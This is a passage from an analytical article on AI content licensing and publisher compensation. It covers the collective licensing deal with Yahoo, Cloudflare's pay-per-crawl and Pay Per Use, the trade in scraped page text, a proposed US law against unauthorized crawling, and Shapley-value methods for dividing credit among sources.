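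A blanket fee at least gives Yahoo no reason to favor free sources over the collective's articles. But it could take business away from Microsoft's marketplace, where Yahoo reportedly pays a CPM. AP, People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media have backed both projects. If Scout can get the same *People* article through either one, using it under the collective license costs Yahoo nothing extra. A publisher that earns more from Microsoft's marketplace may therefore want to opt out of the collective's license with Yahoo.

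Yahoo is also a friendly first customer, because it has supported RSL since the launch in 2025 and owns a lot of content itself. The agreement shows that the collective can write a contract a large company will sign, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google will sign one.

### How the collective divides the fee

The collective and its members worked out the rules for dividing the money, starting with the definition of a "segment", presumably the piece of content that counts as one use. A publisher's earnings depend on how an AI product uses its content, such as retrieving it, grounding an answer in it or displaying it, and on whether the answer credits the publisher. In an example quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), checking a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting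 the Associated Press.

Suppose someone asks Scout when the bridge will reopen. Scout might take the date from the city's website and use the Gazette's article only to confirm it. Or it might display a paragraph from the investigation and name the newspaper. The displayed paragraph should earn more, which seems fair because a reader who has seen it has less reason to visit the Gazette's site. Google's pilot would pay nothing for using the article only to confirm the date.

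The reason to pay a publisher more when it is credited is less obvious, because a citation already gives it some visibility. If the AI builder paid a fee per use, a higher price for cited material would give it a reason to leave out the credit. The blanket fee avoids this because crediting the Gazette changes how the publishers divide the money but not how much Yahoo pays.

The exact weights don't seem to be public. At the launch, Leeds promised "clear, incentive-aligned allocation rules" and said the internet didn't need "another black-box payment experiment", probably a reference to Google's pilot. Publishers that helped write the rules may know the weights, but other publishers can't yet calculate what they would earn by joining.

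Such rules could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the collective has $2 million to distribute after its costs. A publisher earns one point for each fact checked against its articles and three for each passage displayed with credit. Over a year, Scout uses the Gazette's articles for 200,000 checks and 100,000 displays, which earns the newspaper 200,000 + 300,000 = 500,000 points. If all members together have 20 million points, the Gazette holds 2.5 percent of them and receives $50,000.

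| What happens | Gazette's points | All points | Gazette receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500,000 | 20 million | $50,000 |
| Scout uses every member's work twice as much | 1 million | 40 million | $50,000 |
| Scout uses only the Gazette's work twice as much | 1 million | 20.5 million | About $97,600 |
| The pool doubles and use stays the same | 500,000 | 20 million | $100,000 |

The Gazette earns nothing extra when Scout uses every publisher's work more, because each point is worth less. In the first row, a point is worth 10 cents, or $100 per thousand checks. That is ten times the $10 CPM in the earlier examples, so the invented pool is generous.

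Members also compete with each other for a fixed pool. A publisher could try to collect points by publishing thousands of thin pages that answer common questions, and every point it gained would reduce what the Gazette received. The collective will need rules against this and a way to check the numbers, since the obvious source for them is Scout's own software. RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet* lists auditing among its services but doesn't explain how an audit would work.

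### Mather Economics' estimate

On the day of the launch, the publishing analytics firm Mather Economics published a report estimating that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. The firm said this market could be larger than US display advertising in three years. According to Guaglione, Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and used an economic model that includes scaling laws, which are formulas researchers fit to past results to predict how much an AI model improves with more training data and computing power.

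Weyl and Castro Fernandez describe a similar method in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*. They argue that scaling laws and economic theory together show what share of a model's value comes from its training data. The proportions in which a company mixes its data then show how much each kind is worth. For example, if the company gives journalism more weight than social media comments, it presumably finds journalism more valuable.

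A simplified calculation shows where a figure such as 20 percent could come from. Suppose that 1 percent more training text, with the same computing power, would raise an AI company's revenue by 0.2 percent. Economists often assume that buyers in a competitive market pay for each input according to how much revenue a little more of it would add. The text's suppliers would then together receive 20 percent of revenue. Mather's model may well be more complicated.

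The biggest problem with applying the estimate to the collective is that these scaling laws describe training, while Yahoo is paying for material that Scout uses in its answers. A newspaper article from this morning may be very valuable in an answer about this morning's news but worth almost nothing as one more article among billions in a training set. The estimate could be too low or too high for grounding, and we can't tell which from scaling laws for training data.

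Publishers also supply only some of the text that models learn from, alongside computer code, books, forums and other sources. If the collective's members supplied a tenth of the text's value, 20 percent for all text would mean 2 percent for them. An AI company could also pay far less than the text is worth to it if a court calls the copying fair use or a free source is nearly as good.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) says that current models of growth and production don't explicitly include data as a distinct factor, and that fundamental questions about how to do so remain unresolved. It is also unclear who paid for Mather's report. Its publication on the launch day suggests some coordination with the collective, which benefits from a high number.

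Boyden had earlier called AI licensing a "$100 billion opportunity" for publishers. If he meant $100 billion a year, then even at Mather's rates AI companies would need to earn about $290 billion to $670 billion a year to pay it. I would treat both figures as arguments about what publishers' work might be worth, and as poor forecasts of what publishers will earn.

### Where the comparison with music fails

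The collective models itself on music-rights societies such as the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). In 2008, a federal court in New York set a fee for Yahoo, AOL and RealNetworks after they failed to agree on one with ASCAP.

ASCAP had proposed 3 percent of the companies' US revenue after certain deductions, according to Garvey Schubert Barer's *Court Sets Online Companies ASCAP Royalty Rate* (2008). For Yahoo and AOL, which offered much more than music, ASCAP would apply the rate only to the part of that revenue that music accounted for. If a site earned $100 million and music accounted for a tenth of that, the fee would be 3 percent of $10 million, or $300,000. The court found no fundamental fault with this formula, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Cameo Clips* (2008). Yahoo's and RealNetworks' fees later went to an appeals court, so the 2008 amounts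 weren't final.

An AI license based on revenue needs a similar adjustment. Scout also answers questions that need no publisher's work, such as what 15 percent of $80 is, and Yahoo could reasonably object to sharing revenue from those answers. Mather's 15 to 35 percent looks ambitious next to ASCAP's 3 percent, although ASCAP's license covers only the songwriting, not the recording.

The comparison with music is weakest on whether the buyer needs a license. A radio station knows it has to pay for the songs it plays, whereas many AI companies believe that fair use lets them copy articles for free. If the two sides in music can't agree on a price, a court can set one. In 2018, Congress created a compulsory collective license for part of music streaming, according to Copyright Clearance Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021). The ILC has no such court or law to rely on, and can't make OpenAI negotiate.

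In Denmark, a collective called DPCMO represents almost the entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, so an AI company can't easily turn to a rival Danish newspaper. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three other search engines for the snippets they display. But its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that it has no deal with most of the major generative AI companies, so representing nearly every publisher was apparently not enough to secure those deals. DPCMO has sued OpenAI.

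Counting uses is also harder than in radio, because a station plays one song at a time while an AI answer can combine six articles and a government website. Leeds acknowledged the difference when he compared the collective to Spotify, saying that "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different".

The comparison with ASCAP fails almost completely for training. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points to technical and economic reasons why the ASCAP model doesn't transfer to training language models. One of the collective's own sample licenses permits training in return for a royalty whenever an AI application uses the content to generate a result. But a trained model doesn't look up the Gazette's article, so there is no use to record.

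### SPUR's standard for recording use

Any system that pays by use needs a reliable record of what AI products do with an article. The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition is trying to standardize that record. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded it in February 2026. On October 12, SPUR announced more than 40 new members, including *The New York Times*, the news agency Agence France-Presse and *The Economist*. It now has over 80 members in more than 20 countries, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026).

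SPUR doesn't sell licenses, and its members make their own deals. *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SPUR had published version 1.0 of its first standard by October 2. Under the standard, according to Stanciuc, AI companies log each time they retrieve an article, draw on it in an answer, credit it, or show it to someone. They then send the log to the publisher.

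These events closely match the ones that affect payments in the collective, so SPUR's records could supply the counts for a license like Yahoo's. If Scout and Copilot both reported displays in the same way, the Gazette could also see which paid more per display. But the AI company still writes the record and could leave uses out, even in a common format. SPUR also can't force anyone to adopt the standard.

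### Whether competing publishers may set a price together

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, because buyers then can't get a better offer from one of them. The collective's design comes close to such an agreement. When it launched in 2025, it said its standard could "establish fair market prices and strengthen negotiation leverage for all publishers", Engadget reported.

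Its main defense is that membership isn't exclusive. Boyden said publishers that can get a better deal directly with an AI company should take it. The US Supreme Court considered similar arguments about music in 1979 and ruled that blanket licenses aren't automatically illegal, partly because no single songwriter can sell a license to a whole catalog. Likewise, the Gazette can't sell access to 3,000 brands. But courts can still weigh a particular license's harm to competition against its benefits, and ASCAP has operated under an antitrust decree since 1941.

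Joint selling by small publishers probably removes very little competition, because Yahoo was never likely to negotiate separately with the Gazette and every newspaper like it. The concern is greater for large members such as People Inc. and USA Today Co., which already sell to AI companies themselves. If they agreed not to accept less than the collective's price, AI builders would lose the competition between them, though there is no sign that they have made such an agreement.

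Publishers can also argue that the buyers have too much power. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market with many creators and one AI company. In the model, even with strict copyright, the company's bargaining power leads creators to put less effort into good work than is best for society, and the most original creators suffer most. This is a decent argument for letting publishers negotiate together, although the real market has several buyers. It doesn't show that the collective's rules would help original work, since the Gazette's investigation could earn fewer points than a routine page about bridge opening times, even if it took four months.

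A common license could increase competition among AI companies. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that licensing can concentrate access to content in a few firms. A startup might be able to pay a small percentage of its revenue for a common license even if it can't afford 50 separate contracts.

No competition authority seems to have challenged the collective, and with only one customer it has little power to raise prices. Organizing a boycott would be legally riskier. Each publisher may decide on its own to block a crawler that doesn't pay, but an agreement among thousands of competitors to block the same company could be illegal. Yet losing all the publishers' content at once may be the only threat serious enough to make the largest AI companies buy a license.

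## Charging crawlers, and the trade in scraped content

A publisher can ask AI companies for money without a boycott by setting up its own website to refuse any crawler that doesn't pay. An AI company can then pay, do without the page, try to get around the block, or buy the text from another company that has already scraped it. Which it chooses depends mostly on what each option costs.

### Why an AI builder might pay

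Scraping costs money even when nobody charges for the pages. Allen and Smith write in *Human Native is joining Cloudflare* that a builder has to run the crawlers and then process what they collect, which can include duplicates, spam and illegal material. Sites that block crawlers add to the cost. Advanced scraping services charge up to $22 per 1,000 pages, according to Digiday's *Another AI threat emerges for publishers*, which cites TollBit, a startup that helps publishers charge AI bots.

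Suppose an AI builder wants 100,000 pages from the Harbor Gazette and newspapers like it. Paying the newspapers 1 cent a page would cost $1,000. A scraping service could cost up to $2,200, at a top price of $22 per thousand pages that presumably applies to the sites that are hardest to scrape. But if the newspapers don't block crawlers, the builder might collect the pages itself for $50. The newspapers can charge $1,000 only if they can make scraping cost about that much.

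An AI builder might also pay to reduce its legal risk or to get better material. Allen and Smith mention a British video AI company that threw away its training data after getting better results with data it licensed through Human Native, the data startup that Cloudflare bought. They don't name the company or give any figures, and the example is about training on video, so it is weak evidence of how much the Gazette's articles are worth in a chatbot's answers.

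### How pay-per-crawl works

Cloudflare launched pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A newspaper that uses Cloudflare sets one price per request for its whole site, then chooses whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it.

The AI builder first registers its crawler with Cloudflare and connects a payment account. The crawler then adds a cryptographic signature to every request, so that Cloudflare can check who sent it. Anyone can copy a crawler's name, and DataDome, which sells protection against bots, warns that a site that admits crawlers by name alone may let in impostors.

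When the crawler requests the bridge investigation, it receives error code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* uses 1 cent in its examples and describes two ways to pay. The crawler can repeat the request and offer exactly the listed price, or it can state a maximum in its first request, such as 2 cents, and get any page that costs that much or less. If the offer is high enough, the crawler receives the article and a record of the charge. Otherwise, it gets another 402. According to Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?*, Cloudflare is the "merchant of record", which means that it is formally the seller, bills the AI builder and handles the payment for the newspaper.

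A single price for the whole site is a serious limitation. The Gazette has to charge the same for a four-month investigation as for a page of bus times. If it charges 5 cents for everything, a crawler with a maximum of 2 cents will skip the bus times too, even though it would have paid 2 cents for them.

Cloudflare doesn't seem to have published how much publishers earn from pay-per-crawl. At 1 cent a page, 100,000 paid requests would bring in $1,000. On its sign-up page in July 2026, Cloudflare still invited publishers and AI companies to apply for a private beta.

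TollBit offers a similar service, which redirects bots to a separate address where they can pay for the page. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies as Cloudflare does, identifies bots for its customers and works with TollBit to charge the bots. Akamai has also warned publishers that bots "simply move on" when content is hard to get. If another newspaper has summarized the Gazette's investigation and charges nothing, the crawler may go there instead.

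### From paying for crawls to paying for uses

Cloudflare now agrees that the number of crawls is a crude measure of value, since one crawl can supply thousands of answers and repeated crawls may supply none (Conroy, *Making AI search smarter*). In July 2026, it therefore began turning pay-per-crawl into a service called Pay Per Use, which entered beta on September 30.

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a system in which AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the billing, payments and reporting. The system began with two smaller search companies. Ceramic.ai planned to pay publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com planned to let AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. Pay Per Use is closer to what Microsoft's marketplace offers than pay-per-crawl is. Cloudflare sees each request itself under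 pay-per-crawl, but has to rely on the buyer's report under Pay Per Use.

Another new service, the Monetization Gateway, lets websites sell to buyers they don't know. Lohe (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, explains that websites could not sell very cheap things to strangers because collecting a payment cost more than it was worth. If a card company charged 30 cents per transaction, the fee on a 1-cent page would be thirty times the price. The gateway takes payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, through x402, the protocol AWS also uses. The gateway was in a closed beta by October 1, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*.

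The clearest sign that a large AI company is paying for any of this comes from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who says that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Cloudflare and OpenAI had announced a research pilot on such signals in July. Conroy writes that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, so the hints could save OpenAI a lot of computing.

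But OpenAI is paying to avoid useless visits, not to use the articles. The hints could reduce what a publisher earns from pay-per-crawl. If half of the Gazette's 100,000 paid requests were for unchanged pages and the crawlers stopped making them, its income would fall from $1,000 to $500. It would save some money on serving the pages, but probably much less than $500.

In July, Cloudflare also announced that from September 15 it would block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*. More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare's network, so the change could affect many pages. It does less to help publishers sell content for grounding, because the default applies only to training crawlers.

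### What Cloudflare bought with Human Native

On January 15, 2026, Cloudflare announced the purchase of Human Native, which ran a marketplace where AI developers could license data. Human Native also had software that made messy material searchable and usable for developers. Cloudflare did not disclose the price, according to *Cloudflare Acquires AI Data Marketplace Human Native*.

This fills a gap in pay-per-crawl, which sells access to a web page as it is. Suppose the Gazette has 40 years of articles, some of them only as scans of printed pages. Few crawler operators would pay for the scans, but an AI builder might pay for clean text with a date, a subject and a record of who owns the rights.

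Cloudflare also plans to replace some crawling with a subscription system, the AI Index. Participating sites would send out an update whenever their content changed, and developers would subscribe to these updates. Cloudflare is in a good position to offer this because it already delivers the sites' pages. It also has no popular chatbot, so it has less reason than Microsoft to want publishers' content to be cheap. But it still needs AI companies to buy, and the two partners it named for Pay Per Use are much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

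### How well blocking works

About 30 percent of AI bots' scraping visits violate an explicit instruction in robots.txt, according to TollBit data in Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. One publishing executive told Digiday that robots.txt is currently useless. The other 70 percent of visits include those to pages that bots were free to read, so the figure doesn't measure how often bots obey the file. A few aggressive bots could also account for many of the visits.

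Several companies have published widely differing figures on how fast scraping is growing. TollBit's quarterly increase comes from The Current's *The battle between news publishers and AI bots is heating up*, DataDome's figure comes from Pachal's *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), and the other two come from Digiday.

| Company | What it measured | Period | Growth |
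|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | AI scraping | Third to fourth quarter of 2025 | 20% |
| DataDome | Scraping | One year, reported in September 2026 | 185% |
| Akamai | AI bot activity | 2025 | 300% |
| Human Security | AI scraper traffic | January to December 2025 | 597% |

These companies monitor different websites and count different things. TollBit's data comes from sites that use its service, many of them publishers. Akamai's customers include many shops, and commerce received 48 percent of the AI bot activity it recorded, while media received 13 percent. DataDome also looks well beyond publishing. For an earlier report, it examined more than 16,900 websites in 22 industries and called only 2.8 percent fully protected (DataDome, 2025).

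DataDome also found that "bad" bot traffic had grown 124 percent in a year, more than nine times as fast as human traffic. Pachal takes this to mean that more bots are scraping sites that told them not to. That may well be true, but companies like DataDome usually count other kinds of bots as bad too, such as those that try stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets.

All four companies sell tools for detecting, blocking or charging bots, so they benefit when publishers are alarmed. They all report growth, so the direction of their figures is probably right, but the figures don't measure how well blocking works. If the Gazette installs better software and bots respond by trying ten times as often, its bot traffic will rise sharply even if every attempt fails. The share of attempts in which the bot gets the article would be a more useful figure.

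TollBit found that some scrapers could retrieve the full text of paywalled articles. A publishing executive told Digiday that scraping companies are hard to block because they use so many tactics, and most publishers rely on a single tool to stop them. Paul Bannister of Raptive expects AI companies to buy from scrapers more often as publishers block the AI companies' own crawlers.

Articles also reach AI companies through other websites. Publishers that sell their stories to large portals can block every crawler on their own sites and still find the stories in AI products, according to Digiday's *From ad tech tax to AI data brokers*. When they complain, AI companies often blame the portal's settings. If the Gazette licenses its bridge investigation to a portal, it would need the portal to block the same crawlers it blocks on its own site.

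Blocking may still be worthwhile, because a publisher loses very few readers by doing it. TollBit (2026) reported that AI applications supplied 0.12 percent of referrals, compared with 80.5 percent for Google. The share of people who clicked through from AI platforms to publishers without licensing deals had fallen from 0.8 to 0.27 percent. Like People Inc., *The Atlantic* now blocks bots by default, admitting only those from companies with which it has a commercial or strategic deal. These publishers can't stop every scraper, but they can make scraping slower and more expensive, which they need to do in order to charge.

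### The companies that sell page text

An AI builder that doesn't want to run crawlers can buy search results and page text from companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily. The builder's software sends a question, and the seller's software finds relevant pages and returns their text. The builder's model can then write an answer without visiting the publishers' sites.

Asplund, in *Ex-employee at Exa on building search infrastructure for AI data pipelines*, describes one user whose system sends Exa 5,000 queries a day and gets back 50,000 to 100,000 results, about 80 percent of them relevant. If each result were a page that cost 1 cent, this user would owe publishers $500 to $1,000 a day, or roughly $180,000 to $365,000 a year, with about a fifth of that going to irrelevant pages.

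Media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein identified 21 such companies in a report on what he calls the "scraper economy". His list also includes Firecrawl, Brave, You.com, Bright Data and Perplexity's Sonar. He found more than 70 of their customers, including IBM, Apple, Salesforce, the law firm Latham & Watkins and AWS. Amazon, which owns AWS, was planning a marketplace where publishers would get paid.

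Goldstein found the customers listed on the sellers' own websites, which is good evidence that they bought something, but not that they bought news articles. He told Digiday that retailers, for instance, use the data for pricing. Digiday also corrected its story to say that Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, is not a customer of the scraping company Diffbot.

The sellers also differ a lot. Brave runs its own search engine, while Bright Data sells tools for collecting data from other people's sites. Whether a particular company breaks the law depends on how it gets the pages, what it passes on and whether fair use covers the copying, though Digiday calls the whole trade a "black market". The legal case is much stronger against a company that gets around a paywall and sells the full article than against one that sells links and short extracts.

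Companies like Exa can reasonably argue that customers pay them to find the relevant pages among billions and deliver clean text. Search engines did similar work without paying publishers, but they sent readers to publishers' sites. These companies mostly send text to software, which doesn't view ads or buy subscriptions. Goldstein accuses the industry, and Parallel in particular, of rebranding scraping as "agent infrastructure" while leaving open who gets paid.

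He says publishers have no licenses with these sellers and make no money from them. That is a little too sweeping for the whole list. You.com, one of the sellers listed, is also one of Cloudflare's partners in Pay Per Use. Perplexity has shared some revenue with publishers, including *Time*, since 2024, although that program was for its own answers and may not cover what it sells through Sonar. Neither arrangement is evidence that publishers receive more than a small part of what customers pay.

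### Where the $1 billion estimate comes from

Pachal, who runs The Media Copilot, writes that one estimate puts this market at about $1 billion. He cites Goldstein's report, which cites Mordor Intelligence, a firm that sells market research. Many readers therefore get the estimate third-hand, without Mordor's reasoning.

The $1 billion figure seems to cover web scraping in general. If so, it includes money that shops pay to track competitors' prices, which no newspaper could claim. If a tenth of it were for publishers' articles, that would be $100 million a year, twice what News Corp gets from OpenAI, to divide among thousands of publishers. They couldn't expect all of that, because the sellers have to pay for their search software and computers. The figure is decent evidence that companies will pay for web data, but a poor guide to how much publishers are losing.

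### Buyers without bargaining power

Pachal thinks a real market is forming for content that AI products use in answers, but that publishers lack the leverage to set a price in it. He doesn't see the same happening for training, because few companies will build a system to pay for content that a court may soon rule they can use for free. AI companies mostly aren't rushing to buy current information, although he would expect them to, since it is worth more to products that use it well.

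Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting, has suggested a simple explanation: most content isn't unique enough. An AI product needs only one good enchilada recipe, so a thousand sites with good recipes will compete until the price is close to zero. Pachal replies that this looks right only if you count nothing but deals with publishers. Companies do pay resellers for content from the web, but most of that money doesn't reach the people who made it.

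Both could be right. Exa's customers pay to search everything at once. Exa could drop the Gazette if the newspaper demanded 1 cent per article, but it couldn't drop every local newspaper in the country without its customers noticing.

Goldstein therefore argues that publishers don't need to create new demand, only to organize their supply. This is a good argument for collective licenses and large marketplaces, but it assumes that customers will keep buying at a higher price. The user in Asplund's interview might pay an extra $180,000 a year for licensed results, or it might send fewer queries, accept fewer results, or switch to a seller that still scrapes.

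The last possibility is why blocking and bargaining power depend on each other. One executive who spoke to Digiday compared the situation to music in the days of Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy songs for free, before iTunes and Spotify offered a convenient way to pay. Publishers now have several systems that could give AI companies a similar way to pay, but they haven't made free copies of their work much harder to get. The record companies also had clearer law on their side when they sued Napster.

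### Proposed laws against unauthorized crawling

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an online advertising trade group, also wants Congress to clarify the law for publishers. On February 2, 2026, the day before Microsoft announced its marketplace, the IAB released a draft of the AI Accountability for Publishers Act. Its chief executive, David Cohen, told the group's annual meeting that "free riding isn't just unfair. It's stealing," according to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping* (2026).

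IAB's draft *AI Accountability for Publishers Act* (2026) relies on unjust enrichment, the legal principle that someone who profits unfairly at another's expense has to give up the gain. Anyone who uses a bot to take copyrighted content for generative AI would need the owner's express consent in advance. A company could get consent directly or by following the license terms in a file on the site, such as those written in RSL. A vague clause in a site's general terms of service wouldn't count as consent.

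A publisher could sue for the reasonable value of the content or its own lost profits, including those from readers who no longer visit, whichever was greater. It could also claim the profits the company made from the content, plus legal fees. Damages would triple if the company, even through carelessness, ignored robots.txt, hid what its bot was for, or used one bot for both search and scraping. Suppose a license for the Gazette's investigation was worth $500, and the newspaper lost $2,000 in profits because people read an AI summary instead. It could claim $2,000, or $6,000 if the bot had ignored robots.txt.

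The draft also covers anyone who "causes a third party to deploy a bot". This could include a company that hires a scraper to collect the Gazette's articles, but it is less clear whether it would cover a customer who buys text that Exa had already collected. The publisher would also have to find out who took the article, which is hard when a scraper disguises its bots and sells to 70 companies.

Under the draft's most radical sentence, the act would supersede the section of US copyright law on fair use. The IAB presumably means that AI companies couldn't raise fair use as a defense against these claims. Read literally, the sentence could affect critics, teachers and everyone else who relies on fair use, so Congress would almost certainly need to rewrite it. The draft exempts academic research only if it is non-commercial, anonymizes the content and makes no money.

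As of early December 2026, the draft was not law, and no member of Congress seems to have introduced it. A related bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue AI companies that use their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. It doesn't seem to have passed either chamber.

The Trump administration is a major obstacle to either bill. Pachal reports that the Justice Department has told a court that training AI models on publishers' content is fair use, and that President Trump has dismissed the idea of paying for the content because "China's not doing it." A bill limited to AI answers might have a better chance, because the department conceded in the same filing that output that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be "transformative", which would weaken a fair use defense.

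## How to price one source's part in an answer

Microsoft promises to pay for "demonstrated value", Google pays for significant contributions, and the Internet Licensing Collective gives some uses more weight than others. All three need a way to divide credit when an answer draws on several sources. Suppose someone asks Copilot why the bridge closed and when it will reopen. Copilot fetches ten pages, including the Harbor Gazette's investigation and an article from an invented rival, the Harbor Times.

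There are four main ways to measure the Gazette's part in the answer. Copilot could count how often it fetched the article, or how often it cited the article. It could remove the article and see how much worse the answer gets. Or it could calculate the article's Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding the article, taken across every order in which the sources could be added.

### Counting retrievals and citations

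Counting retrievals is the easiest method, because the search software already has a list of the pages it fetched. But a fetched page may contribute nothing to the answer. If ten pages split 10 cents equally, the Gazette earns 1 cent whether the model took the whole answer from its investigation or used none of it.

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) tested ways to split payment among Amazon reviews that an AI model had summarized. The test covered 24 products, with two questions per product and eight reviews per question. Equal payments differed from Shapley values by more than 150 percent on average. Weighting each review by how closely it matched the question reduced the average error to a little over 30 percent. That method still rewards copies because it scores each review separately, so ten versions of the same relevant remark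 all score well. The percentages may overstate the errors in money, since a small overpayment to a nearly useless review counts as a huge percentage error.

Citations are supposed to show which pages the model used, so they seem like a better measure, but AI products cite very differently. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models read a median of ten relevant pages and cited a median of five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92 percent of answers, so a fee per citation would have paid publishers almost nothing for those answers.

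Newer models cite sources much more often, at least when told to. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7 percent of its answers, the lowest rate of the six models tested, but it ranked third in accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources second most often and ranked fifth. Six models are too few to rule out a connection between citation rate and accuracy, but citing often clearly doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

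A model can also cite a page it didn't use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

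Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9 and 15 percent of the model's cited sentences switched to the altered passage, but only 3 percent did on questions based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan used a small model, so the rates may differ for Copilot or Gemini. Three other versions of the model, which developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, did no better, probably because the reward didn't depend on which page the model cited.

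### Removing one source

*ProvenAI* (2026) measures whether an answer cites the right documents separately from whether those documents influenced it. It tests influence by removing a document and checking whether the answer or its citations change.

To turn this into a payment, the AI company also has to grade the answers. It writes one answer with every source and another without the Gazette's article, and a person or an AI model scores both. If N is the full set of sources and v is the value of the answer they produce, the credit for source i is:

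**v(N) − v(N without i)**

Suppose either newspaper alone would make the answer worth 6, and both together make it worth 8. The unit could be cents or a grader's points. Without the Gazette, the answer's value falls from 8 to 6, so the Gazette gets 2. The Times gets 2 for the same reason, which leaves 4 of the 8 unassigned.

The missing 4 is the value of what both newspapers report. Suppose both report that inspectors found a cracked girder, which is worth 4 to the reader. Only the Gazette explains why the city missed the crack, and only the Times gives the reopening date, each worth 2. If Copilot removes the Gazette, the answer loses the explanation but keeps the cracked girder, which the Times also reported. Removing the Times instead loses only the reopening date, so neither newspaper gets credit for reporting the crack, even though the answer would be much worse if neither had.

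### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, for the general problem of dividing what a group achieves together. Imagine the sources arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for how much it improves the answer when it arrives. The order matters, because whoever comes first gets the credit for anything the sources share, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average:

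**φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(P with i) − v(P)]**

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of source i, and n is the number of sources. P is the set of sources that come before i in a given order. The sum runs over all n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

With two newspapers there are only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Gazette adds | Times adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gazette, then Times | 6 | 2 |
| Times, then Gazette | 2 | 6 |
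| Average | 4 | 4 |

The two credits now add up to 8. Each newspaper gets 2 for what it alone reported, plus half of the 4 for what they both reported.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists four conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The credits add up to the full value of the answer. Two sources that always add the same amount get the same credit, and a source that never adds anything gets none. If someone grades an answer in two ways and adds the grades, each source's credit for the combined grade is the sum of its credits for the two separate grades. Publishers could still disagree with the result, because none of these conditions depends on what an article cost to produce. The Gazette's four-month investigation earns no more than a rewritten press release that improves the answer equally.

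To turn these credits into payments, Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest multiplying the revenue from an answer by the share that goes to publishers and dividing the result in proportion to Shapley values. They mention ProRata.ai, which shares its AI search revenue equally with its sources but keeps its scoring method secret. If an answer earned 2 cents and publishers received half, the Gazette would get half a cent for its 4 out of 8, or $5 per thousand such answers.

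### Whether most articles are too replaceable to earn much

Suppose that n sources contain the same information, and any one of them makes the answer worth 8. In every order, the first source to arrive adds 8 and the rest add nothing. Each source comes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is 8/n. Under removal, each source gets zero when n is greater than 1, because the remaining sources still supply the same information.

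| Identical sources | Each gets under removal | Each gets under Shapley | All get together under Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.008 | 8 |

This supports much of Brian Morrissey's argument, which Pachal reported, that most content is too replaceable to earn much. If there are 1,000 equally good enchilada recipes, each is worth almost nothing under either method. But as a group they are still worth 8, which their owners would split under Shapley. The price falls to zero only if the owners sell separately, because an AI company that already has one recipe loses nothing by refusing another. A seller acting alone therefore can't demand more than the removal value.

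A collective could in principle demand the full 8, the amount the company would lose if all 1,000 recipes disappeared, but only if there is no good recipe outside the collective. If a single free one remains, the company can refuse the whole group and lose nothing. Shapley values are therefore a reasonable way to divide money a buyer has already agreed to pay, but they don't give the buyer a reason to pay it.

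The result also supports Nikhil Kolar's view that irreplaceable sources command higher prices, because a source with no substitute gets the full 8 under both methods. But the price also depends on how much the answer matters to the buyer. If 40 sites could supply medical advice worth 80 equally well, each has a Shapley value of 2, the same as the Gazette gets for a local fact worth 2 that only it has. Kolar told Digiday that each buyer would do its own calculation based on its revenue, so the same article could be worth 80 to one AI builder and 2 to another.

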